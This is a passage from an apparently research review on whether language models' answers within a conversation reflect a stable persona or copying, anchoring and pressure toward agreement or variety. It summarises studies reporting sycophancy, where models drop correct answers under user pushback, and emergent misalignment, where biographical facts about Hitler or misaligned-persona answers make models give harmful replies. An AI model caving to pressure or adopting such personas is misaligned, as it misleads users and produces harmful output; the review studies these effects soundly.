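Sandhan and colleagues take this to mean that the two GPT models kept something of their own personality and that the other two relied entirely on the history. The difference in susceptibility is large, but the experiment can't separate copying or anchoring from a persona, because C is a letter, the middle of the scale and the neutral opinion. A model that repeats letters would choose C, and so would one that had inferred an extremely noncommittal speaker. Moving the neutral option to another letter after the false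 history would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The false history was also far more uniform than anything these models would have written themselves, so the experiment shows how far they can be pushed without measuring how much their own earlier answers affect later ones.

Pairs of statements with opposite meanings provide better evidence of copying. The inventory contains 73 such pairs, including "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", as well as 38 pairs with similar meanings. The four models generally agreed with themselves on the similar pairs but struggled with the opposite ones, and keeping the history didn't solve the problem. A steady character would be consistent on both. (The scoring was a little harsh, because it counted two neutral answers to an opposite pair as a failure.)

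The researchers also compared three orders of the statements: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles barely changed. Those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait. Grouping is risky in a persona test because if a model copies its last few answers and those all concern sociability, the copying will look like a stable level of sociability.

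Another result seems weaker than the researchers suggest. They had the GPT models play 32 fictional characters and found that keeping the conversation history brought the characters' profiles closer to human ratings. Their alignment scores rose by about half a point, to between 68.7 and 68.9. Random answers scored 67.4, so the measure hardly distinguishes a good portrayal from a random one.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use their history differently. Model size also seems to matter. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reworded personality questions in 100 ways and compared models with and without the conversation history. Keeping the history made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. At temperature zero, a small change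 in wording can flip an early answer, and a model that relies on its history may then change its later answers to match. Answers would then vary more between runs but be more closely correlated within each run. But the study measured only how much the answers to each question varied, so, like CAPE, it doesn't show how strong that correlation is.

### How far one answer moves the next

For two yes-or-no questions, a simple formula connects copying to correlation. Let Δ be the chance of a yes on the second question after a yes on the first, minus the chance after a no. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall shares of yeses. Then

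r = Δ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) / √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two shares are equal, the correlation is simply Δ. For the two personas from earlier sections, Δ and r are both 0.64.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured Δ directly in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong used six questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote either Yes or No into the conversation as the model's first answer, then recorded the probability of a yes on the second question. The two versions of the text differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in that probability.

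In 21 of the models, the probability of a yes moved by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model it moved by 71 points, always in the direction of the first answer, which looks like copying. The shift in the other models is much smaller than the 64 points the two personas would require, but it is still large enough to make alpha misleading. If every pair of questions in a ten-question run correlated at 0.06, alpha would be 0.39, and at 0.22 it would be 0.74.

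But in 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, a yes on the first question lowered the chance of a yes on the second in more than half of the pairs. Some of this makes sense, since a model that has called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The behavior of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is harder to explain by the meaning of the questions. When the system prompt told it to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, its answer to the first question made the same answer to the second more likely in only 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. A persona test on this model could therefore find a positive correlation with one prompt and a negative one with the other, using the same questions.

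Armstrong also compared each model's internal state after a yes with its state after a no. The difference pointed in much the same direction for all four topics. Removing this one direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-trained models left at least 75%. Most of the effect therefore depends on a general signal for yes or no, which fits copying better than it fits a character. However, the signal's effect varies with the later question, and removing it also changed how a few models answered questions asked alone.

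Two features of the experiment affect how far the figures apply to a persona test. In about two-thirds of the pairs for the instruction-trained models, the model's second answer already had a probability of at least 99%, so the probability had little room to move. A persona test uses questions on which the model's probability is split between answers, and the shift on those may well be larger. Armstrong also forced the first answer, so some conversations contained answers that the model would almost never have given.

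#### Verdicts and estimates

The influence of earlier answers might build up over a longer conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. They made some judgments at the start of a new conversation and others after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were either 90% yes or 90% no.

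The earlier verdicts changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. Five of them had as much effect as fifty, whereas in a Pólya urn, where each verdict makes the same verdict more likely later, fifty would have had more. Five one-sided verdicts also had the same effect wherever they appeared in a fifty-turn conversation, but a model that repeated only its last verdict would have reacted most strongly when they came at the end. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's own verdict varied as on items where it was fixed.

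Temkit describes the change as a pull toward the earlier verdicts. But the paper defines a positive score as a move toward them, so the average score of −0.054 is a move away. The direction of the effect is therefore less clear than its size. About 7% of the replies couldn't be classified as yes or no, and under the least favorable assumption about them, the effect nearly disappears.

Anchoring can also happen before the model has given any visible answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes estimation questions in which a figure on one side of a threshold would be good and one on the other side bad. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer was on the good side in 92% of cases when the first estimate in its reasoning was on that side, but in only 48% when the first estimate was on the bad side. The researchers suggest that the model probably anchors on its first estimate.

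The figures also suggest that anchoring doesn't explain all of the correlation. Opus 4.8 stayed on the good side 92% of the time but on the bad side only 52% of the time, and anchoring alone doesn't explain the difference. Most models also reasoned for longer after a bad first estimate. A preference for the good side, or better evidence for it, would help explain both results. Some of the link between the first and final estimates could also come from reasoning that the model wrote before either of them.

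A persona in the prompt can make answers correlate even when the model can't copy from one to another. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the same persona description in separate sessions, and scores for openness to experience correlated at 0.61 between the sessions. The description made much less difference for conscientiousness, so even an explicit persona doesn't determine every trait. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.6 in one long conversation can't tell from its size whether it comes from something like a persona description or from heavy copying.

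### What happens when the order changes

When every run has the same questions in the same order, the wording of an earlier question can't create a correlation, because it is identical in all runs and only the answers differ. If the order varies between runs, it can create a correlation, as can mixing temperatures or system prompts.

Tosato and colleagues found that question order affects answers considerably. They gave personality questionnaires to open-weight models in 250 random orders, at temperature zero so that there was almost no sampling randomness. Even for models with over 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers exceeded 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A researcher who wants to vary the order could use a few orders, run each many times, and treat order like any other setting in the permutation test.

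Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, applied a rule from research on human surveys. Ask questions A and B in both orders, and count how often the two answers match. The rule states that the share of matching pairs should be the same in both orders:

P(yes, yes) + P(no, no) with A first = P(yes, yes) + P(no, no) with B first

For one pair of questions, A and B, the order affected the answers. The models answered no to both every time when B came first, but yes to both in 39% of cases when A came first. This is consistent with the models sometimes answering yes to A when it comes first, always answering no to B when it comes first, and then repeating their first answer. If they always repeated their first answer, the two answers would match for every pair in both orders, and the rule would hold perfectly.

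The same is true of weaker copying. Suppose that A and B get yeses with probabilities a and b when asked alone, and that the second answer copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. The share of matching pairs is then

c + (1 − c) × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

which doesn't change if we swap a and b. A model can therefore satisfy the QQ equality and still be copying. The overall shares of yeses are a better guide, since copying drags the second question's share toward the first's. Near-certain answers cause a further problem. On eight matched items, Kang classed about 78% of the measured positions as saturated, meaning that the models' probabilities left hardly any room for an order effect. Asking the models to answer as survey respondents left the figure at 79%.

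In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) examined how a change of order affects the correlations themselves. GPT-4o answered a 50-item personality questionnaire as an American or a Chinese-American persona. Yuan compared two summaries of each set of answers, the average scores on five traits and the pattern of correlations between answers.

When the orders matched, the correlation pattern reached 84%, compared with 76% for the average scores, so the correlations carried information about the persona that the averages missed. The figures here probably describe how accurately each summary could identify the persona. Both summaries did worse when the order changed, but the correlations lost more. Their performance fell by 42% when the orders did not match, while random ordering reduced the performance of the averages by 21%.

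Yuan concludes that the pattern of correlations isn't an intrinsic property of the persona. We would expect this if models copy or react to nearby answers, because a new order gives each question new neighbors. A persona whose answers are independent of one another would keep its pattern in any order, but a more human persona, which takes the previous question into account, might not. The study covers only one model and two assigned personas, so we can't assume that the default assistant would behave the same way.

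### Carry-over in human surveys

People's answers also depend on what they have just said. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Many people who had just claimed this right for American reporters seem to have felt obliged to extend it to Communist ones.

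In 1988, Jack Feldman and John Lynch proposed a general account, self-generated validity, in which a survey can create the opinions it is supposed to measure. Someone with no ready opinion on a subject has to form one on the spot, and can base it on an earlier answer. According to Feldman and Lynch, this happens when the earlier answer comes easily to mind and seems more informative than anything else the person can recall. The survey may then find a clear relationship between, say, people's beliefs and their intentions, although many of them had neither before the interview.

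The theory predicts more carry-over on subjects where people have weak opinions. Temkit's models similarly shifted more on items they were unsure about. The theory also predicts that better information weakens the influence of an earlier answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) offers a loose parallel. Judge models saw another model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, and they tended to reuse the original answer. Explanations of GPT-4's answers reduced this reuse most, by 20 to 30 percentage points, when GPT-4 had been wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. Because the judges saw another model's answers, the experiment measures anchoring on a verdict and not self-conditioning.

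People seem fairly resistant to carry-over from one question to the next on personality questionnaires. Sandhan and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kraig Schell and Frederick Oswald, which found that people's scores hold up well when researchers group or shuffle the questions. A person asked whether they like parties can usually draw on years of experience, so their previous answer adds little.

Survey researchers can also check how much of a correlation the interview created by asking half of the questions a few weeks after the other half, when people have largely forgotten their earlier answers. Any correlation that remains must come mostly from lasting differences between people. This check can't work for an ordinary language model, because its answers in a fresh context are always independent of its earlier ones.

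## Does the conversation itself push answers together or apart?

People expect answers in a conversation to agree in some cases and differ in others. Someone who claims to hate risk and then recommends a gamble seems to owe an explanation, while someone who asks three times for a baby name probably wants three different names. A model that has learned from human conversation may follow both expectations. Coherence pressure is any feature of a conversation that favors answers that agree with earlier ones, and it can make the answers in a run correlate even without a persona. Variety pressure is any feature that favors answers that differ from earlier ones, and it can hide the correlation a persona would cause or even make it negative.

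### The same question thirty times

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 on 36 questions. They asked each question in 30 separate conversations, and then 30 times in a row in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. They shuffled the order of the options each time but kept the wording the same. For each of nine topics, one question asked for an opinion, one for a random choice, one for an easy fact and one for a hard fact.

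When asked for a random digit in fresh contexts, GPT-4o said 7 about 70% of the time. In the long conversation, 7 made up only about 10% of its answers, as it would if all ten digits were equally common. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the share of 7s much less, to about 40% in fresh contexts.

The table shows how often GPT-4o gave its favorite answer, averaged over the topics. The examples come from the topic of numbers.

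| Kind of question | Example | Fresh contexts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% |
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% |

Answers to easy facts hardly changed. Across all eight models, the favorite answer's share fell by 41 percentage points on random choices and 27 on opinions. Four of the models also answered two-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and the favorite answer's share fell from 94% to 77%.

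### A real preference, or a hint about variety?

Vo and colleagues define an answer's B-score as how often a model gives it in fresh contexts minus how often the model gives it in one long conversation. They interpret a high B-score as a bias that the model can correct once it sees its own answers. On a matter of opinion, they take a score near zero as a sign of a genuine preference. For example, GPT-4o favored Biden over Trump in fresh contexts, both when asked to vote and when asked to choose at random. In the long conversation, it kept voting for Biden, but its random choices split about evenly.

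This is a sensible way to distinguish a habit from an opinion, but the result has another explanation. Repeating a request for a random choice suggests that the user wants a variety of answers, while repeating a request to vote doesn't, because a person can consistently vote for the same candidate thirty times. The model may be following these conventions. If so, whether an answer stays the same under repetition depends on the kind of question, and is little evidence of how strongly the model prefers that answer.

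Some of the opinion questions fit this explanation well. One asked for a sentence describing the CEO of a technology company and offered four ethnic groups to choose from. In the printed examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro always made the CEO Asian in fresh contexts, but in the conversation it made the CEO Asian, then African, and later Caucasian. A human writer asked repeatedly for the same sentence would probably vary it too.

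With hard facts, repeating the question may suggest that the last answer was wrong. Vo and colleagues think the extra turns let a model reconsider, but *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that asking again doesn't correct wrong answers. The format may matter, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that whether a model corrects itself or gives in when challenged depends on how much it can write before answering again.

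A B-score near zero could also come from copying. Suppose a model picks between two candidates at random, with equal odds, and then repeats its first answer 29 times. Half of the conversations contain only one candidate and half only the other, so each candidate averages 50%, the same as in fresh contexts. The average B-score is then zero although the model has no preference. A researcher can detect this only by comparing the conversations with one another, because averaging removes the differences between them.

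### Filling a quota

Newer models also balance their answers, even when the prompt gives them no reason to. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Each model made ten decisions in a row and saw its earlier choices and a reminder that every decision used the same probabilities.

When the two letters had equal probabilities, random choice would produce a switch half the time. Five of the six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, switched between 80% and 99% of the time, while Nemotron 3.5 Lightning switched only 41% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4 31B's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in only about 12 of 48 sequences of coin tosses. When one letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences.

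These results favor the second explanation of the B-score experiment, at least for random choices. A model that merely lost its bias would produce uneven runs, as a coin does, but these models seem to adjust their later answers to balance the earlier ones.

We can work out what this does to the correlation. If every run of ten answers contains exactly five yeses, the variance of the total is zero. Ten answers with a variance of 0.25 each and 45 pairs then give

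0 = 10 × 0.25 + 2 × 45 × c

where c is the average covariance. It comes to −0.028, a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. No set of ten such answers can have a lower average correlation. A researcher looking at a single pair of questions would need about 640 runs to detect a correlation this small, but the missing variation in the totals would be obvious after a few dozen.

Variety pressure can also cancel the effect of a persona. Take the two personas from earlier sections, whose answers correlate at 0.64. Suppose that with probability v the model deliberately gives the opposite of its first answer, and otherwise answers as the persona would. The correlation between the two answers is

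r = 0.64 × (1 − v) − v

which is zero when v is about 0.39. Two very different personas would then leave no trace in that pair of answers.

A test for persona commitment asks different questions, so it should create less pressure to vary the answers than asking the same question thirty times would. But ten similar choices between a safe option and a risky one may still lead the model to balance its answers between the two.

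### When the user pushes back

The other speaker can apply pressure more openly. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) put 700 multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024 and challenged their correct answers for eight rounds. Some challenges were neutral, such as "Are you sure?", and others appealed to expertise or to majority opinion. In one, the challenger pretended to agree with the model but named a wrong answer.

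GPT-4o answered 78% of the questions correctly at first and averaged 71% over the follow-up rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started higher, at 85%, but averaged 63%. Llama 3.3 70B started at 65% and averaged 42%. GPT-4o's average fell to 64% when the system prompt described a friendly user who might not understand everything, but stayed at about 71% when the prompt described a skeptical user.

If an interviewer challenges every answer and the model reverses each one with probability f, whatever its persona, the correlation between the final answers shrinks. For answers with a 50% share of yeses,

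r after challenges = (1 − 2f)² × r before

A reversal rate of 20% would cut the two personas' correlation from 0.64 to 0.23.

An interviewer who takes sides has a different effect. If the interviewer favors the cautious option in every run, all the runs shift in the same direction. But if the interviewer is another language model, the side it favors may vary from run to run. Suppose it favors yes in half of the runs and no in the others, and the model being tested answers yes 70% of the time when the interviewer favors yes and 30% when it favors no. The answers then correlate at 0.16, and ten of them have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.66, because all the answers in a run follow the side the interviewer favors in that run. Fixed, neutral replies from the interviewer avoid this problem.

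*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured such pressure in 11 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Each model first judged whether an action in a short story was wrong. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without one line of pushback and compared the second verdicts. This separates the effect of the pushback from changes that occur anyway when a model answers twice.

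Models that gave in to a stated opinion were not generally the ones that gave in to a bare challenge. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38 percentage points more often than no pushback did, but a mild challenge added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge 22. Stating an opinion over several rounds also produced more agreement than stating it once in all three models studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026).

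Huang and Zhang found that the stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on questions where 21 separate answers had all agreed. This is their most important result for a persona test, which uses divided questions by design and so works where models are easiest to push. But models differ widely, and Opus 5 didn't move even on divided questions.

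#### Pressure without pushback

Models also tend to keep an answer once they have given it. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of fresh contexts but has called it acceptable this time. If it answered again independently, it would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time. Huang and Zhang found that, without pushback, models switched away from such minority verdicts at only about 53% of the independent rate, or roughly 42% of the time in this example. When the earlier answer included reasons, they switched at between 37% and 40% of the independent rate. If the 53% figure also holds for majority verdicts, two verdicts without reasons on the same question would correlate at about 0.47.

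This seems to contradict the B-score experiment, where asking the same question again led to more varied answers. The experiments differed in both their models and their requests. Huang and Zhang introduced the second question with "To settle it one way or the other," which calls for a final verdict. The B-score experiment repeated an identical request for a digit thirty times, with no such cue. Asking again can therefore push answers together or apart, depending on how the model interprets the repetition.

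The topic may matter too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that appeared in more than one conversation with Llama 3.1. The model's answer to the same question sometimes changed between conversations, generally more often when a conversation kept to one topic. A persona test with only money questions might therefore produce more carry-over than one that mixes money with travel and medicine.

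### Personas that fade

A persona may also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran each dialogue for over 100 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open-weight models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and gave the model the same test questions at each point.

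The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a character. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from the model's default ones had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept more of the character, but even the largest lost some of it. Every dialogue fit within the models' context windows, so the persona description was still in the context.

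To see what fading does to a persona test, let b be the default chance of a yes and p(z) the chance when persona z is at full strength. Let the weight w_t say how much of the persona remains at question t, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). The chance of a yes at question t is then

p_t(z) = b + w_t × (p(z) − b)

If the answers are otherwise independent, the covariance between questions s and t is

Cov(X_s, X_t) = w_s × w_t × Var(p(Z))

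The correlation therefore depends on both where the two questions come in the conversation and how far apart they are. The table compares a steady persona with one whose weight falls from 1 to 0.25 over 100 questions, using the same two personas as before and a default of 50%. The last row shows the copying model from the previous section, which repeats its previous answer 60% of the time.

| What governs the run | First two questions | Last two questions | First and last |
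|---|---|---|---|
| Steady persona | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fading persona | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Repeating the previous answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the persona fades during the conversation, answers to the last two questions barely correlate, while answers to the first and last questions correlate more. Copying the previous answer produces the opposite pattern. A researcher who compares only near and distant questions, without checking whether the pairs come early or late, could mistake a fading persona for copying or copying for a fading persona.

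The evidence on fading may not apply directly to personas that nobody assigned. If a model settles into a character through its own answers, each further answer in character could strengthen it. But the model might also revert to its default more easily, since the context has no description of the character. A test of ten questions is also much shorter than these dialogues, so the persona may have little time to fade.

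The default assistant can drift as well. Anthropic measured how closely the internal activity of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) resembled the activity typical of a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant when discussing coding but moved away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Questions about shutdown or feelings could therefore create some of the variation that a persona test is meant to detect. If some runs drift further than others, late answers would correlate with each other more strongly than early ones do, the reverse of what we would expect from fading.

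### Telling the model what to do

Instructions don't reliably remove these pressures. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told every model to stay in character, but the characters still faded. Most models in Foster's study balanced their choices even though he reminded them that each decision used the same probabilities.

Asking a model to ignore the earlier conversation can also fail. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), three models answered a factual question correctly and then received a series of messages pressing them to change the answer. A final message told them to answer from their own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". The models still gave false answers in 17 of 46, 4 of 34 and 3 of 31 cases. No model gave a false answer when the researchers put the final message in a fresh context.

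If a model followed an instruction to be consistent, which some survey simulations include, the correlation would rise whether or not a persona was present. The instruction also doesn't specify what consistency means, so the model could keep to the same level of caution or just fill in the form the same way each time.

Telling the model to treat each question separately may not be safer. If a model without private text truly ignored its earlier answers, the correlation would disappear, just as it does when a researcher removes those answers, even though a cautious person who considers each question on its merits is still cautious. A milder instruction, such as telling the model that it needn't match its earlier answers, would leave them available as evidence of a character. We would then expect a persona's influence to survive better than a mere tendency to look consistent, though the failures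 above suggest that some of that tendency would survive too.

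## Do earlier answers shift unrelated ones as a real persona would?

Copying, anchoring and coherence pressure mostly link answers that are similar in form or subject, while a persona also links answers that differ in both. For example, someone who keeps all their money in savings probably reads the safety card on a plane, but we can guess this only from our idea of what such people are like. So the best behavioral evidence that models infer a character from earlier answers comes from experiments where those answers have no obvious bearing on the later questions.

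### Answers to nonsense questions

In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) asked models questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" A reader can't infer anything about the speaker's morals from a yes or a no. Radmard tested whether a list of such answers could still transfer a persona from one conversation to another.

The model first played either an aligned persona, which gave safe advice, or a misaligned one, which gave harmful advice in a single area such as medicine, finance or sports. After it answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it nonsense questions and recorded the probabilities of yes and no. These differed between the two personas, so even one nonsense question helped to tell them apart.

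Radmard then put the questions that best separated the personas into a new conversation, without the persona prompt or the advice. In one version, each question had the answer that the misaligned persona favored more than the aligned one did. In another, each had the opposite answer. A control conversation had the same questions in the same order but random answers. The two personas had earlier written replies to safety questions, and Radmard measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the aligned and misaligned replies.

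In Mistral Small 24B, misaligned replies were more probable after answers from the misaligned persona than after random answers. Answers collected after one kind of bad advice also affected other kinds, which suggests they conveyed something closer to a bad character than to bad ideas about a single topic, such as sports. The questions were the same in every version, so the yes-or-no answers alone must have caused the difference.

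The selection of questions and answers made this signal much stronger than it would be in an ordinary conversation. Suppose one persona says yes to each nonsense question with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45, and the two start out equally likely. Ten answers that all lean toward the first persona raise its probability to

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹⁰) ≈ 0.88

But if the first persona really answered ten questions, four or five of its answers would be "no", and the probability of that persona would rise to only about 0.55 on average. Radmard acknowledges that the experiment amplified the effect by choosing the questions and by measuring the probabilities of prepared replies instead of letting the model write its own.

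The random control also doesn't rule out that the model was reacting to a speaker who agrees with everything, which could have happened if the misaligned version happened to contain mostly yeses. Some of the questions contain a "not", which makes this less likely. A stricter control would keep the number of yeses the same but move them to other questions.

Radmard's strangest result came from removing the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions, while leaving the bad advice in the conversation. For Mistral, this consistently reversed the effect, so answers collected after harmful advice made later replies safer. Radmard suggests that the model had become defensive after seeing dangerous advice it couldn't explain, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact. The result matters for a test of persona commitment because such a test has no persona prompt either. The model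 has only the earlier text to go on, and here it seems to have inferred the opposite of what we would expect.

Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results. Only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every category, and the model's financial advice hardly changed in response to any of the answers. Removing the persona prompt strengthened the effect of the sports answers on sports advice rather than reversing it. So some models can infer a character from answers that look meaningless, but which character they infer is hard to predict.

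### A few facts about a life

Biographical facts have a much larger effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of questions and answers about someone's life, such as "Where were you born?" and "I was born in Austria near the German border." All the answers were true of Adolf Hitler, but they covered harmless matters such as favorite music and daily habits, and no single one identified him. The researchers then asked the model for personal details, such as its name and its mother's name, or for its views on unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations.

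After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after fifteen it nearly always did. Another model scored its answers to the five unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, and the average fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from 91 to 74, because many of the questions, especially those about AI and society, were unlikely to bring out Hitler's views.

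The share of Hitler answers followed an S-shaped curve, which is what we would expect if the model weighed the facts as evidence. In the simplest version, every fact adds the same amount a to the log-odds of the persona, which start at b:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + a × k

where P is the probability of the persona after k facts. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact multiplies them by 3.16. The persona then has a probability of about 3% after three facts, 50% after six and 97% after nine. A handful of answers can therefore seem to have no effect just before they take over the conversation.

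How unrelated answers change also depends on the character. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a Gemma model with 24 harmful characters, from Stalin to Voldemort, and 20 benign ones, such as Marie Curie and Gandhi. With the longest lists of facts, the model took on the harmful identities in 93% of its answers and the benign ones in 97%. Its average alignment score was 11 as a harmful character and 90 as a benign one, a large gap, though the test used only two alignment questions per character. Kim, Berczi and Ududec followed up the Hitler experiment with nine personas and thirteen models. They found almost no misalignment when models took on harmless figures, but models playing harmful ones expressed those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%.

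It is hard to explain this as copying. The format is the same for Curie and Stalin, and a birthplace or favorite composer contains no opinion about power that the model could repeat. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov et al., 2026), narrow examples in the context made models broadly misaligned, but those examples showed bad behavior themselves, so imitation is a more plausible explanation there.

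Two further results suggest that the facts have to describe a particular person together. Berczi and colleagues also tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Earlier researchers had changed models' behavior broadly by training on these lists, but putting up to 90 examples in the context had essentially no such effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports an experiment with historical figures such as Darwin. Lists of neutral facts and lists that mixed facts about different people didn't reproduce the effect that facts about a single figure had on the model's internal states.

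The persona can also depend on formatting in a way that a person's character doesn't. Berczi and colleagues put facts about Hitler inside special tags and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model answered as Hitler almost every time the next question had the tags, and much like the assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern. A model can therefore switch between two characters in one conversation based on the question's format. If a persona test alternates between two formats, answers might correlate within each format but not across them.

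These experiments show that models can infer a whole character from a few facts when their training data contain a great deal about that character. The answers in a persona test are less helpful because they don't identify anyone. A model can't look up what a person who chose a savings account thinks of mountains, so it has to rely on a general sense of which traits go together.

### From one questionnaire to six others

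Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested that general sense with ordinary people. They used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had filled in seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness, mood and satisfaction with life. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and asked a model to answer the other six as that student, then repeated this for every student and every questionnaire. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

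The model answered every question in a separate call, without its earlier answers in context, which rules out self-conditioning. If the model's loneliness scores correlate with the students' real mood scores, the model must have connected mood with loneliness.

Larger models reproduced the human pattern of strong, weak and negative correlations more closely than smaller ones, but they also exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues plotted the models' correlations against the human ones and measured the slope, which is 1 when the two are equally strong overall. The slope was about 0.5 in the smallest models and about 1.5 in the largest.

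Some of that exaggeration could come from noise in the human answers, since a student who misreads a question or ticks the wrong box weakens the human correlation. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the Cronbach's alphas of the two questionnaires. If two scales with alphas of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.40. After this correction, the models with at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. Hsu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Liu and colleagues found corrected slopes close to 1, but it always predicted from the same personality questionnaire.

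It would be a mistake to conclude that the larger models play unusually coherent people. A slope above 1 is also what we would expect from a good guesser. Let A be a student's score on one scale and B the score on another, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.4. The best guess for B, given A alone, is

B̂ = 0.4 × A

This guess has a correlation of exactly 1 with A because it leaves out everything about the student that A doesn't predict. A model that guesses well and always gives its most probable answer, as the models did here, will tend to produce answers that correlate more strongly than real people's do.

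The prompt's instruction to maintain "consistency with this psychological profile" may also have contributed. The names of the questionnaires seem to have mattered less. When the researchers removed them for 50 of the students, Qwen 14B Instruct still had an uncorrected slope of 1.40.

*Answering the persona, not the person* provides more direct evidence of guessing. The study built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 15 questions about each person's attitudes. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own answers. The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual person.

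The profile also accounted for two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Asking again with the same profile did little to restore the individual differences, because the models gave the typical answer for that kind of person nearly every time. The variation between repeats was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

### How consistent is a person?

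We need some idea of how closely one person's opinions are related before we can say that answers shift as a real persona's would. Political scientists have argued about this for sixty years. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) summarize the main positions in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*.

In 1964, Philip Converse argued that most people's political opinions are only weakly connected. Someone's opinion on taxes does little to predict their opinion on foreign aid, except among the minority who follow politics closely. People also often change their answers when an interviewer asks again, perhaps because many of them never had a real opinion.

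Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that some of this instability comes from poor measurement. Survey questions are vague and the options rarely fit exactly, so a person with a firm opinion can still give different answers. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder developed the argument in 2008, using many questions about each issue. Suppose people's real views on two issues correlate at 0.6, but only 40% of the variance in any single answer reflects the real view. Single answers on the two issues then correlate at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If we average five equally good questions on each issue, the share of variance that reflects real views rises to 77% and the correlation to 0.46, so the same people look more consistent.

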